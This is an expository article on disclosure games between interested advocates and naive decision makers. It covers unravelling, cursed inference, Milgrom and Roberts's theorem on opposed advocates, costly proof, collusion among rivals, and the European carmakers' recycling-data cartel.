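# When competing advocates fail to reveal information to naive decision makers

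## Disclosure, silence and naive inference

In game theory, a disclosure game, or persuasion game, is a model in which someone who knows certain facts and wants a particular decision chooses which facts to show the decision maker. He can withhold facts but cannot falsify them. Economists use these games to study sales, company reporting, regulation and litigation. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives two everyday examples of people with a stake in the outcome selecting what their audience sees. The officers of a firm offering shares present an audited financial statement and a demonstration of their new technology, and a furnace salesman shows a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime than some of its competitors.

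Many institutions let more than one interested party make that selection. A criminal court hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, a legislative committee hears witnesses from both sides of a bill, and a buyer can listen to two rival firms. The usual defence of such arrangements is that each side will reveal what the other hides. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, listed the effectiveness of an adversary system among the questions that persuasion games could help to answer. The question is pressing when the decision maker is naive, meaning that she understands what the advocates prove to her but infers nothing from what they leave out. Unlike a sceptical decision maker, who can protect herself surprisingly well against a lone advocate, she depends on somebody else to reveal what the advocate leaves out.

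### The disclosure game

An advocate is a party who has, or may have, information and wants the decision maker to make a particular decision. The state is the set of facts that matter to her decision. In the simplest version of the game, there is one advocate, who knows the state exactly, while the decision maker knows only which states are possible and how likely each is. The advocate sends a message, and the decision maker forms a belief about the state and then chooses. The benchmark for the outcome is the full-information decision, which is the one she would have made if she had known the state.

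In Milgrom's 1981 version, the advocate is a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and the decision maker is a buyer who chooses how many units to buy. The salesman's commission rises with the quantity, so he wants the buyer to think the product is as good as possible, whatever its real quality. His report is a set of possible data that must include the true data. He can report a set with a single member, which discloses everything, or the set of all conceivable data, which amounts to silence. He can also report something in between, such as that the product meets or exceeds a certain standard.

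Truthfulness in this sense is a weak requirement. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, which sets up nearly the same game, Grossman (1981) points out that a seller whose diamond weighs one ounce is being truthful if he says it weighs at least half an ounce.

Hard evidence is a message that the advocate can send only if it is true. The weight of a diamond qualifies, because the seller can guarantee it in writing and take the stone back if an impartial party finds that it weighs less. So do the medical school from which a doctor graduated and the number of malpractice suits against him. Cheap talk consists of claims that an advocate can make freely and that nobody can check. Grossman's example is a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. A patient cannot verify this, largely because "best" is vague, and an account of the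 doctor's work detailed enough to make it precise might take years of medical training to follow. The line between hard evidence and cheap talk therefore depends on how difficult a claim is to explain and check, as well as on the kind of fact it concerns. A seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can sometimes offer a warranty against breakdown instead, which would be expensive for the seller of a bad car to honour.

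### Unravelling

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely, and the product is worth exactly its quality to the buyer. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. He receives whatever the buyer thinks the product is worth. If both options would bring the same price, he discloses the quality.

If no seller disclosed his product's quality, the products would be worth 3 on average, and a buyer would pay 3 for any of them. A seller with a 4 or a 5 would do better to prove his quality, and one with a 3 would do no worse. Once those sellers disclose, only sellers with a 1 or a 2 remain silent, and a buyer who understands this will pay no more than 1.5. The seller with a 2 now gains by disclosing. That leaves only the seller with a 1, who gets 1 whether or not he discloses. Economists call this process unravelling, because buyers' scepticism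 about silence forces a single advocate to disclose everything.

Vague statements unravel in the same way. Grossman describes a seller of closed boxes that may each hold from zero to a hundred apples. If the seller states that a box contains at least six apples, a rational customer concludes that it contains exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. She assumes the worst case consistent with his statement, so he can do no better than to tell her everything.

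Milgrom's more compact proof does not follow the rounds of reasoning one by one. In the five-quality case, a seller can always prove his quality, so whatever he reports in equilibrium must bring him a valuation at least as high as that quality. A buyer who updates correctly is right on average, so her valuations must average 3, the same as the qualities. If her valuation is never below the true quality and the two have the same average, they must be equal in every case, so she learns everything that matters to her decision.

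To get this result, Milgrom has to require that the buyer respond to each report in her own interest, as a real buyer who had just seen a test certificate presumably would. This rules out the odd case in which she commits to ignoring every report. The seller would then have no reason to make an informative one, and neither of them would gain by changing course alone.

The argument also requires that disclosure cost little or nothing, that the buyer know where the seller's interest lies, and that she know he has the evidence. Milgrom in effect allows her to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he acknowledges is an extreme assumption. A buyer who thinks the seller may have no test results cannot treat their absence as proof of a bad product.

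### Naive, credulous and sceptical decision makers

Unravelling depends mainly on how the decision maker interprets silence. A sceptical decision maker knows the advocates' motives and draws correct inferences from both their statements and their silence. A naive decision maker understands proven facts but does not change her beliefs when the advocates stay silent. A credulous decision maker also infers nothing from silence, but she believes unproven claims as well.

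A naive buyer in the five-quality game values a product of undisclosed quality at 3, the average of all five qualities, whoever stays silent. Sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 disclose, while sellers with a 1 or 2 stay silent and receive 3. The undisclosed products are worth 1.5 on average, so she overpays by an average of 1.5 when the seller is silent. Because this happens in two cases out of five, she overpays by 0.6 per purchase on average. The process stops after its first round because she never lowers her valuation of undisclosed products.

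The credulous buyer differs from the naive one when the seller makes a claim without proof. Suppose a salesman tells each buyer, "It's a five, but I don't have the test report with me." The sceptical buyer reasons that any seller would claim a five and that one who really had a five would have brought the report, so she values the product at 1. The naive buyer ignores the unproven claim and infers nothing from the missing report, so he still values the product at 3. The credulous buyer believes the salesman and offers 5.

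She is by far the worst off of the three. Every seller tells her that he has a five, and none needs to prove it, so she pays 5 for products that are worth 3 on average. Her average loss is 2, more than three times that of the naive buyer. The naive buyer does not believe unproven claims and errs only in how she interprets a seller's silence, so calling both buyers "gullible" would hide the difference between them.

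### Cursed inference

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) gives a more general account of this error. It starts from the winner's curse, the tendency of bidders at auctions to overpay because they overlook what their rivals' lower bids imply about the value of the object. In the model, a player correctly predicts how often other people take each action, but underestimates how far those actions depend on what those people know. A parameter χ (chi) measures the error, from 0, where the player is fully rational, to 1, where she is "fully cursed" and infers nothing about other people's private information from their actions.

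Applied to silence, the model gives a simple formula. A buyer with parameter χ values a silent product at

χ × (average of all products) + (1 − χ) × (average of the products that are in fact silent).

At χ = 1 this is 3 in the five-quality example, regardless of which sellers stay silent, so the naive decision maker is equivalent to the fully cursed one. This equivalence requires assuming, as Eyster and Rabin explicitly do, that the cursed player believes a fact that someone has proved to her. The assumption is needed because their general definition does not cover games in which the available messages depend on the truth, and a player who discounted even proof would make a mistake that the naive decision maker does not.

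Even partial cursedness leads sellers to withhold some facts. In the example, the seller with a 1 stays silent at any χ above zero, because silence then brings him more than 1. The seller with a 2 always discloses if χ is one third or less and always stays silent if it is more than one half. Between those values either outcome is an equilibrium, because silence brings him more than disclosure only if he is expected to stay silent.

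Eyster and Rabin checked the idea against a laboratory experiment that Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey published in 1989. Four sellers each had an object worth between 1 and 125 cents, with every value equally likely, and could reveal or conceal the value but not misstate it. Four bidders then competed for the objects. With rational bidders, practically every seller should reveal. With fully cursed bidders, sellers should conceal every value below 63, and bidders should pay 63 for a concealed object. Sellers concealed 85 of 240 objects, which were worth 31 cents on average but drew an average winning bid of 39. Experience narrowed this gap, with averages of 23 and 27 among subjects who had already played more than ten times.

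Misreading silence may not explain all the overbidding. Laboratory subjects bid too high in auctions of this type even when no bidder has information relevant to another's valuation. About half the bidders here bid more than any degree of cursedness would explain, while the other half were close to fully cursed. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested how people interpret silence in a simple game between one sender and one receiver, and also asked the players what they believed. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they had repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, which suggests that they hid information because they expected it to work.

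A later refinement of the theory seems to conflict with these results. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, propose that people neglect the information in events they must imagine but infer correctly from events they observe. A buyer who has just watched a seller decline to show a certificate seems to have observed an event, so by this theory she should be suspicious. Perhaps people do not register an omission as an event in the way they register a bid or a vote. In any case, the naive decision maker is best treated as a limiting case. Real people depart from it by different amounts, and practice affects how far.

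Real markets also mix the two kinds of buyer. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016), in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, analyse a monopolist who must set one price for a mix of fully cursed and rational buyers. If he discloses, he can sell to everyone at the true quality. If he stays silent, he can charge the cursed buyers the average quality but loses the rational ones. With the five qualities above and no production costs, a seller of quality 2 stays silent only if more than two thirds of buyers are cursed, and a seller of quality 1 only if more than a third are. Rational buyers thus protect cursed ones, at least where a single seller cannot charge them different prices.

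### Why a rival looks like the remedy

One can respond to buyers' naivety by teaching them to distrust silence or by letting a second advocate speak. Suppose that a rival of the seller also knows the quality, can prove it, and would gain if the buyer paid no more than the product is worth. When the quality is 2 and the seller keeps quiet, the rival proves this to the buyer. The naive buyer does not have to think about anyone's motives, because she understands proof when she sees it.

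In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between advocates is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated decision maker, but it can be if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed. Advocates have opposed interests if, whenever a decision differs from the full-information decision, at least one of them would prefer the full-information decision.

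Comparing two advocates with one, for the same decision maker, shows how much a rival contributes. In the five-quality game, a rival saves a naive buyer 0.6 per purchase but saves a sceptical buyer nothing, because she has already inferred the quality through unravelling. Comparing a naive decision maker with a sceptical one, given the same advocates and evidence, shows how much of a loss is due to naivety. With a single seller, the naive buyer loses 0.6 and the sceptical buyer loses nothing, so naivety accounts for the whole loss. Where a sceptical decision maker would lose just as much, greater scepticism would not help, and the cause must be the advocates' motives, what they know or what they can prove.

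## Why opposed advocates should reveal the truth

A rival protects a naive buyer because he gains by proving what the seller hides. Milgrom and Roberts generalized this observation. Suppose that several advocates with opposed interests know the state and can each prove it at no cost. In equilibrium, where no advocate could do better by changing only his own message, the decision maker makes the full-information decision in every state, even if she is naive.

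### The proof

Let x be the state and a* the full-information decision. Suppose that in some equilibrium the advocates' messages in state x lead the decision maker to choose a different decision, a.

1. Because the advocates' interests are opposed, at least one of them prefers a* to a.
2. That advocate knows that the state is x and can prove it.
3. If he does so, the decision maker knows the state and chooses a*. The other advocates cannot undo this, because they cannot prove anything false and a complete proof leaves them nothing to add.
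4. He would therefore gain by proving x, which means that his original message was not his best one and the situation was not an equilibrium.

The proof does not depend on what the decision maker infers from silence. That inference determines which mistake she would make if nobody informed her, but the proof works for any mistake, so naivety does no harm. Credulity does no harm either, provided that she gives up an unproven claim once someone disproves it.

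The order in which the advocates speak does not matter either. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, warn that when advocates take turns, one may withhold a fact he would like known because mentioning it would provoke the others into revealing more. In this setting, an advocate can prove the whole state at once, which leaves the others nothing to reveal.

The proof still has a gap because it compares a* with a single wrong decision, while advocates who choose their messages at random may make the decision a gamble between several. If a product is worth 3, a seller and a critic who both like risk could each prefer a price equally likely to be 1 or 5 to a certain price of 3. This cannot happen when the decision maker has only two options, since an advocate who prefers the right one also prefers it to any gamble between the two.

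Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, prove the result for that two-option case. Their model would fit a hospital committee that should adopt a drug only if its net benefit is above zero. The manufacturer wants the drug adopted even if the benefit is slightly negative, while an insurer wants it rejected even if the benefit is slightly positive. Whenever the benefit is above zero, the manufacturer and the committee both favor adoption, so the manufacturer can secure it by proving the benefit. Whenever the benefit is below zero, the insurer can secure rejection by proving that. The committee therefore decides correctly in every equilibrium. Sanesi and Vaccari assume that the committee updates correctly, but this argument depends only on how it responds to complete proof, so it also works for a naive committee.

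The size of each advocate's bias makes no difference, as long as the two are biased in opposite directions. If the manufacturer were the only advocate, the committee could make mistakes only about drugs harmful enough for the committee to reject but not harmful enough for the manufacturer to want them rejected. Adding the insurer removes those mistakes.

The full-information decision is best for the decision maker, but it may leave others worse off. Suppose that adopting a slightly harmful drug would make the committee worse off by 1 and the insurer by 2, but the manufacturer better off by 5. If the insurer's evidence leads the committee to reject the drug, the committee avoids its loss, but the three together are worse off by 2 than if the manufacturer had misled the committee into adopting it. Sanesi and Vaccari show that competition between advocates can lower total welfare in this way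 even when proof is free and complete.

### A seller and a critic

Suppose the earlier product, with its five equally likely qualities, also has a critic who knows the quality and wants the buyer to value the product as low as possible. A naive buyer who hears nothing values it at 3, so the critic proves a quality of 1 or 2, and the seller proves a 4 or 5. If the quality is 3, both may stay silent, but the buyer's valuation is still correct. She therefore pays the right price in all five cases without inferring anything from silence.

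Vague statements do not help either advocate. If the quality is 2 and the seller proves only that it is at least 2, a naive buyer averages the remaining possibilities to get 3.5. The critic can then prove that it is at most 2, which leaves 2 as the only possibility. More generally, either advocate can always make the valuation equal the true quality by proving that quality. The seller will not accept a lower valuation, and the critic will not accept a higher one, so the valuation has to equal the quality.

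This reasoning does not depend on the buyer valuing an undisclosed product at 3. Suppose she wrongly believes that most such products are excellent and would value an undisclosed one at 4.5. The critic then has to prove every quality from 1 to 4, and the seller has to prove only a 5. If she assumed the worst, only the seller would need to disclose anything. Her prior beliefs affect who discloses the quality but not what she pays. Milgrom and Roberts point out that competition can in this sense replace a decision maker's prior knowledge as well as her strategic sophistication.

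Competition can also make up for a buyer's not knowing the advocates' motives. Suppose only one person knows the quality, and he is equally likely to be the seller's agent or the critic, but the buyer cannot tell which. A sceptical buyer knows that the seller's agent would stay silent about a bad product and the critic about a good one. These suspicions cancel out, so she still values an undisclosed product at 3, as a naive buyer would. On average, her valuation is wrong by 0.6. If both people are present, even a naive buyer values the product correctly, without knowing which is which.

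### Payoffs that sum to a constant

Many disputes are about how to divide something. When a court awards damages, each extra dollar the plaintiff receives comes from the defendant, so their combined payoff is the same whatever the court decides (leaving aside legal costs). Such a dispute is called constant-sum, or zero-sum if the constant is zero.

Let U₁ and U₂ be the payoffs of two advocates in state x. If the two payoffs add up to the same number for every decision, then replacing a wrong decision a with the full-information decision a* changes them by amounts that cancel out:

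[U₁(a*) − U₁(a)] + [U₂(a*) − U₂(a)] = 0.

Either both brackets are zero, or one is positive and the other is negative. So unless both advocates are indifferent between the two decisions, one of them gains from the truth and will prove it. The same holds for any number of advocates, because if their gains and losses sum to zero and are not all zero, at least one advocate gains.

The exception for indifference matters when a decision has several parts. Two heirs fighting over an estate will each prove whatever increases their own share. But if the judge must also choose which of two charities receives a fixed legacy, and neither heir cares, nobody has a reason to correct her if she chooses wrongly.

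The theorem does not require the advocates' payoffs to sum to a constant. If a one-point fall in the buyer's valuation costs the seller a dollar and earns the critic ten, the sum changes, but one of them still loses from every mistake. When there are only two options, the strength of the advocates' preferences does not matter. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, observe that if advocates care only about which of two actions the decision maker takes, and at least two of them prefer different actions, one can rescale their payoffs to make the game zero-sum. A prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal meet this condition, even if one cares much more about the case than the other.

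### Zero-sum advocates who must gather evidence

Ravindran and Cui study a different problem, in which the advocates know no more than the decision maker at the start. Each advocate chooses an experiment, such as a clinical trial or a commissioned report, and the decision maker sees each experiment's design and results. The advocates' payoffs are zero-sum and depend only on what she then believes.

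They find that the decision maker learns the state in every equilibrium if and only if the advocates' payoffs are "globally nonlinear". With two possible states, this means that at least one advocate cares which experiments they choose. If the decision maker has a finite number of options, she almost always learns enough to choose the best one, though she may not learn the state if the same option is best in several states.

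Any advocate can reveal everything on his own, so in equilibrium none gets less than full revelation would give him. Since the payoffs sum to zero, none gets more either. Suppose the decision maker sometimes ends up with a belief that suits one advocate better than the truth would, and so suits an opponent worse. Ravindran and Cui show that at least one advocate can then choose an experiment that sometimes comes close to proving one of the states, and use it to push her beliefs towards the region that favours him. This would give him more than full revelation, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

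When payoffs are linear, the advocates' incentive to reveal information depends heavily on whether they already know the facts. Suppose a product is worth either 1 or 5, and the seller's payoff rises in proportion to the buyer's valuation while the critic's falls by the same amount. Before anyone has tested the product, neither side can expect to gain from a test, because if the buyer updates correctly, the possible increases and decreases in her valuation balance out on average. Both advocates may therefore be willing to leave her uninformed. Once they know that the product is worth 1, the critic gains by proving it. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem covers these payoffs because its advocates know the state before they decide what to disclose.

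Ravindran and Cui's decision maker also has a harder task. As a Bayesian, she must combine the results of different experiments correctly and allow for how each was designed. In the argument for Milgrom and Roberts's theorem, the decision maker only has to understand a complete proof. Results about experiments are therefore weaker evidence that competition protects naive people, who may be taken in by a favourable result from a test that nearly always produces one.

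The result also depends on which experiments are available. A version of it still holds, under a mild technical condition, if each advocate can only repeat one basic experiment but can do so as many times as he likes. With a very limited set of experiments, the result can fail, and zero-sum competition can even leave the decision maker with strictly less information.

### What the theorem assumes

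The conclusion is strong because it relies on strong assumptions. In every state where the decision maker would otherwise make a mistake, at least one advocate must meet all of the following conditions.

- He prefers the full-information decision to the one she would otherwise make. It can be a different advocate in each state, but a single state in which they all prefer the mistake is enough to leave her misinformed.
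- He knows the state. Suspecting that the seller is hiding something is not enough.
- He can prove, on his own, everything that matters to the decision, including facts about his opponent's side.
- Proving it costs him nothing.
- The decision maker takes in his proof and acts on it. If she cannot follow it, or loses it among hundreds of irrelevant documents, he gains nothing by presenting it.

Economists often combine several of these premises in a single assumption. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, note that most earlier work on disclosure by several advocates, including Milgrom and Roberts's paper, gives all the advocates identical information. In a trial, this would mean that the defence knows everything the prosecution knows. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that their model rules out hiding an opponent's evidence among useless messages, which amounts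 to assuming that the decision maker can process everything she receives without effort.

A decision maker who draws inferences can manage with much less proof. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) looked for rules of inference that lead to the truth even when the decision maker knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. When she knows only that their preferences conflict, such rules work even if the speakers can prove surprisingly little.

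A variation on the five-quality example shows how inference can make up for missing proof. Suppose the seller can prove nothing and the critic can prove only that a particular false claim is false. The seller names a quality, and the buyer believes him unless the critic refutes him, in which case she values the product at 1. A seller whose product has quality 2 would be refuted if he claimed 5 and would receive 1, so he does better to admit to 2. A naive buyer ignores his unproven claim. If the critic proves that the quality is not 5, she values the product at 2.5, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is still 0.5 too high. The theorem holds for naive buyers only because it assumes that someone can give them the complete proof.

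### When proof is expensive

Even a small charge for proof changes the outcome. Suppose each advocate gains or loses one dollar for each one-dollar change in the buyer's valuation and has to pay $1.20 to prove the quality. The critic still exposes a quality of 1, and the seller still proves a quality of 5, because each gains $2 by doing so. But a seller with a 4 would gain only $1 by correcting a valuation of 3, and the critic would gain only $1 by exposing a 2. Both stay silent, so a naive buyer is wrong by a dollar in two cases out of five.

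Scepticism does not solve this problem. Whatever value the buyer assigns to a product when the advocates stay silent, at least two neighbouring qualities lie within $1.20 of it, and neither advocate will pay to prove either of them. She may estimate the undisclosed products better, but she cannot tell them apart. When proof is expensive, part of the loss therefore comes from the expense and would remain even if she were fully rational. Advocates may also free-ride. If several want the same fact known, each may leave the others to pay for proving it, which is why Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the costly provision of information as a public goods problem.

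Kartik and colleagues found that an additional advocate can even make things worse. In their model, the advocates receive separate pieces of evidence, some may have none, and the decision maker updates her beliefs correctly. If disclosure is free, each advocate reveals the same evidence as he would alone. If it is costly, a seller who has moderately good evidence and faces a critic knows that his silence will make the buyer too pessimistic about his product. But he also expects that whatever the critic reveals will, on average, bring her estimate closer to his own. Disclosure is therefore worth less to him than it would be without the critic, so he is more likely to withhold his evidence.

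The decision maker gains the critic's evidence but loses some of the seller's. Kartik and colleagues show that she can be worse off overall, even though the critic and the seller have opposed interests. They consider this a reason for caution about arguments for adversarial legal procedures, since disclosure is expensive in litigation.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs more than revealing it. In January 2015, for example, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Under such a penalty, each advocate discloses more when he expects the others to disclose more, and an additional advocate always helps the decision maker.

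### What Milgrom and Roberts concede

Milgrom and Roberts make only limited claims for competition. A sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need it, as unravelling shows.

Besides sufficiently opposed interests, they name one case in which competition can make up for a decision maker's lack of sophistication or knowledge, which is when she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. Suppose she wants to maximise the sum of the parties' payoffs. If a* gives a higher sum than a, the parties' gains from switching to a* must outweigh their losses, so at least one party gains and will want her to know the truth. The same holds if she gives some parties more weight than others, provided that every weight is positive.

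Suppose a town council is considering a bypass and cares equally about residents and shopkeepers, who have each sent an advocate. If traffic is heavy, the residents gain 10 from the bypass and the shopkeepers lose 4, so the council should build it, and the residents benefit from proving how bad the traffic is. If traffic is light, the residents gain only 3 and the shopkeepers lose 8, so the council should not build it, and the shopkeepers benefit from proving that traffic is light. The two groups need not be opposed on everything. If the bypass would benefit both, either would be glad to prove it.

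The calculation fails if the council also cares about people who have no advocate. Suppose the bypass would benefit the residents by 3 and the shopkeepers by 2 but cost the town's taxpayers 9. The council should reject it, but neither advocate has any reason to mention the cost to taxpayers.

Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in other settings, only competition combined with "a sophisticated skepticism" is sufficient for effective decisions. The advocates will still prove any fact that at least one of them wants known, but if they would all rather hide a fact, the decision maker has to ask herself why nobody has mentioned it.

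## Facts that every advocate wants hidden

The theorem of Milgrom and Roberts relies on at least one advocate preferring the full-information decision to the mistaken one. It fails if, in some state, every advocate likes a wrong decision at least as much as the full-information decision. A naive decision maker who would make that wrong decision if she heard nothing will then make it, because no advocate gains by speaking up, even if they all know the state and can prove it at no cost.

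Advocates can fail to reveal a fact simply because they are indifferent to the outcome, as with the two heirs who did not care which charity received the legacy. A small reward for disclosing the fact, or a small fine for concealing it, would then bring it out. The failure is harder to cure when every advocate is strictly better off if the decision maker gets it wrong, because the reward must then outweigh what an advocate would lose by disclosing it.

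### How opponents come to share an interest

Advocates can all gain from a decision maker's mistake only if it increases their combined payoff, which is impossible in a constant-sum dispute.

Competing advocates can all want the same fact hidden, most simply when the decision maker has an option that none of them favors. Two sellers competing for an order have opposed interests as long as the customer will certainly buy from one of them. If she might buy from neither, both want to hide any fact that would stop her from buying.

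A private deal can have the same effect even when there is no third option. Suppose the earlier product's quality is 2. If the seller and the critic both stay silent, a naive buyer values it at 3, so the seller gains a dollar. If the buyer's mistake also costs the critic a dollar, no payment between them can leave both better off. But if it costs the critic only 40 cents, the seller can pay him 70 cents to keep quiet, and each comes out 30 cents ahead. The strength of the advocates' preferences, which made no difference to the theorem, therefore matters once they can pay each other. If the critic cares more than the seller, he can pay the seller to keep quiet about a quality of 4.

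Repeated dealings allow advocates to make such trades without money. Suppose two lawyers often face each other, and in one case the first gains 10 and the second loses 1 if a certain fact stays hidden. In the next case the positions are reversed. If they never expected to meet again, each would reveal the fact the other wants hidden, but if both keep quiet, each gains 9 over the two cases. The arrangement holds only if the lawyer who receives the first favour expects enough future cases to make returning it worthwhile. The trade would be pointless if every case were constant-sum, with one lawyer's gain equal to the other's loss, because their combined total over several cases would also be constant.

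### Two rival products

Suppose two sellers offer rival products that contain the same ingredient. With probability 0.7 the ingredient is safe, and either product is worth 3 to the buyer, net of the price. With probability 0.3 it is harmful, and either product is worth −5. Both sellers know which is true, and each can prove it. A seller earns 1 from a sale.

A naive buyer who hears nothing expects either product to be worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6. This is better than buying nothing, so she buys, and each seller gets half the market. When the ingredient is harmful, a silent seller earns 0.5 on average. If he proves the harm, she buys neither product and both sellers earn nothing, so both stay silent. With full information, the buyer would buy only safe products and gain 2.1 on average instead of 0.6, so the sellers' silence lowers her average gain by 1.5.

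If only one product were harmful, the seller of the safe one could double his sales by proving it. Rivalry between sellers tends to reveal the faults that set them apart and to leave hidden the faults they share. (Even the first half of this assumes that a firm can prove facts about its rival's product, which many firms cannot do.)

If sellers can prove that the ingredient is safe, a sceptical buyer takes their silence as a sign of harm and doesn't buy. Sellers of safe products then have to prove safety to sell anything. She therefore buys when she should and loses nothing, which means the loss of 1.5 is due entirely to naivety.

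This conclusion depends on the rule, from the five-quality example, that a seller discloses when he would do equally well either way. Without that rule, there is another equilibrium in which the sellers never disclose anything. Even a sceptical buyer then learns nothing from silence, so she expects 0.6 and buys. A seller of a safe product already gets half the market and would not get more by proving it safe, so he has no reason to disclose. In the five-quality game, he had a reason because a better product brought a higher price. If a few customers refused to buy without proof, he would have a reason here too.

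Scepticism does not help if the sellers can prove harm but not safety. This is realistic, because a few clear injuries may prove that a product is harmful, while no number of healthy customers quite proves that it is safe. The sellers then stay silent whether the product is harmful or safe, because they want to hide harm and cannot prove safety. The sceptical buyer therefore buys and loses 1.5 on average, just as the naive one does.

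The outcome also depends on the naive buyer's initial belief. Suppose the ingredient is harmful with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3. She now expects −1 from either product and will not buy without further evidence. If the ingredient is safe, both sellers can prove it and want to do so. If it is harmful, they say nothing and she doesn't buy. She decides correctly in both states, although the sellers want to hide harm as much as before. This happens once the probability of harm passes three eighths, where her expected value from buying is zero. A rule that keeps a product off the market until someone proves it safe would protect a more optimistic naive buyer in the same way.

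Adding an advocate for buying neither product also solves the problem, even if he does not care about the buyer. He might sell a substitute without the ingredient or work for a consumer group. If he earns 1 whenever the buyer rejects both products, the three advocates' payoffs sum to 1 for every decision, and the theorem applies again. He proves any harm, and the sellers prove safety if he tries to keep the buyer away from a safe product.

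He must care enough about the outcome that the sellers can't pay him to stay silent. Together they would lose 1 if he spoke. If speaking is worth 1 to him, they can't offer him more than he would give up. If it is worth only 0.2, each seller can pay him 0.2, so he gets 0.4 for his silence and each seller keeps 0.3 of the 0.5 it would have lost. A poorly funded consumer group may therefore formally meet the theorem's conditions and still fail to protect anyone, unless its members care about the warning itself or the law forbids the payment.

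Rivals may also keep quiet when exposure would leave the market intact. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* studies firms that sell a basic product and hide the price of an add-on, such as ink for a printer. Suppose a printer costs $100 to make, and a firm sells it for $80 because it expects to recover the other $20 on overpriced ink. An honest rival charges $100 for the printer and sells ink at cost. If the rival warns the first firm's customers about the ink, they will still buy the $80 printer but get their ink elsewhere. This leaves them better off than switching to the rival, even if finding the ink takes $5 worth of time and trouble. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing", and it arises when the add-on has close substitutes. They find that such concealment can flourish in highly competitive markets,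 even when advertising is free. If all consumers updated correctly, they would infer that a hidden price was high, and firms would not hide it. The loss therefore depends on naive customers, and some of the money they overpay subsidizes cheap printers for sophisticated ones.

### Repeated competition without a shared secret

Repeated competition can reduce what buyers learn even when the sellers have no private information. *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion* (Whitmeyer, 2018) analyses two sellers who compete for a new buyer in each period. Each seller's product is either good or bad, and neither seller knows the quality of either product. In every period, each seller chooses a test of his own product, from completely uninformative to conclusive. The buyer sees both results and always buys the product that is more likely to be good, choosing at random if they are tied. Later buyers have the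 same tastes and know all the earlier results. The sellers do not compete on price.

Whitmeyer finds that the sellers choose less informative tests when more periods remain or when they care more about future sales. Suppose each of two products is equally likely to be good or bad. With conclusive tests, a buyer would get a good product 75 percent of the time, failing only when both were bad. If the sellers compete for a single buyer, she gets a good one about 67 percent of the time. If they compete forever and value each period's sales at three quarters of the previous period's, the first buyer gets a good product 60 percent of the time. As the sellers come to value future sales as much as present ones, the figure falls to 50 percent, the same as if she chose at random.

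A bad result does lasting harm because all later buyers will know about it. A good result lasts too, but a seller who is ahead gains less from extending his lead than he would lose from an equal fall. In the limit of complete patience, the leading seller reveals nothing. The trailing seller risks only as much as he must to catch up. If the products are good with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, his test shows half the time that his product is bad, and otherwise raises its probability of being good to 0.6.

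Whitmeyer's buyers are worse off than buyers who face sellers with short horizons, even though they interpret every test correctly. Naivety therefore plays no part in this result. The sellers are not conspiring to stay silent either, because they cannot hide facts they do not know, and their game is constant-sum, since one of them makes every sale. They also do not profit from the buyers' ignorance. In the last example, the leader expects three quarters of the sales and his rival one quarter, however patient they are.

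The result may not carry over to sellers who know their own quality, because refusing to run a good test would then be suspicious. It also depends on the market's permanent memory. Whitmeyer contrasts it with Au and Kawai's single-period model, in which each seller provides more information as the number of sellers rises. He solves only the two-seller case and leaves open what happens if sellers can also choose prices.

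### The carmakers' agreement on recycling

On 1 April 2025, the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their European trade association, ACEA, about €458 million for a cartel concerning old cars. The Commission's announcement, which the trade site Auto Recycling World reprinted as *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*, says the companies agreed not to pay dismantlers for processing old cars. They also agreed not to promote how much of a car people could recycle, recover or reuse, or how much recycled material went into a new one. According to the Commission, they wanted to keep buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, which could reduce the pressure on the companies to do more than the law required. The cartel lasted from 29 May 2002 to 4 September 2017.

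Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a parallel decision on the same day. Alliance News' *UK CMA fines carmakers GBP78 million over green ad, recycling cartel* (2025) reports that it fined ten manufacturers and two trade bodies a total of nearly £78 million. The CMA's decision, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), quotes minutes, emails and interviews that show how the agreement worked.

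European rules required new models to be at least 85 percent recyclable and 95 percent recoverable, where recovery also includes burning material for energy. At two meetings on 29 May 2002, a participant reminded the others that the industry did not regard recycling as a competitive issue and that companies should not use the published information to compete. According to notes of another meeting in the same period, a company whose calculation came out above the targets should recalculate so that its figures stayed close to 85 and 95.

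Minutes from November 2005 record that ACEA asked manufacturers not to be too optimistic with the authorities that approve new models, for example by saying that all their models easily exceeded the targets. The reason given in the minutes was that the authorities might impose stricter rules on everyone if one manufacturer showed off excellent figures. In June 2007, a group of manufacturers put the understanding in writing in the ELV Charta (ELV stands for end-of-life vehicle). It committed them to avoid a "competitive race" in publishing recycling data and extended the understanding to recycled materials.

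The carmakers' shared interest came from having two audiences. They competed for car buyers, so a company with a good figure could hope to win sales by advertising it. But the regulator would see the advertised figure too, and a stricter standard would burden all the carmakers. Several participants told the CMA that they had feared stricter legal requirements if companies published higher figures. Their fear was plausible, because the Commission's action plan of March 2020 called for the EU to consider mandatory recycled content for certain materials, according to the recitals of a later regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

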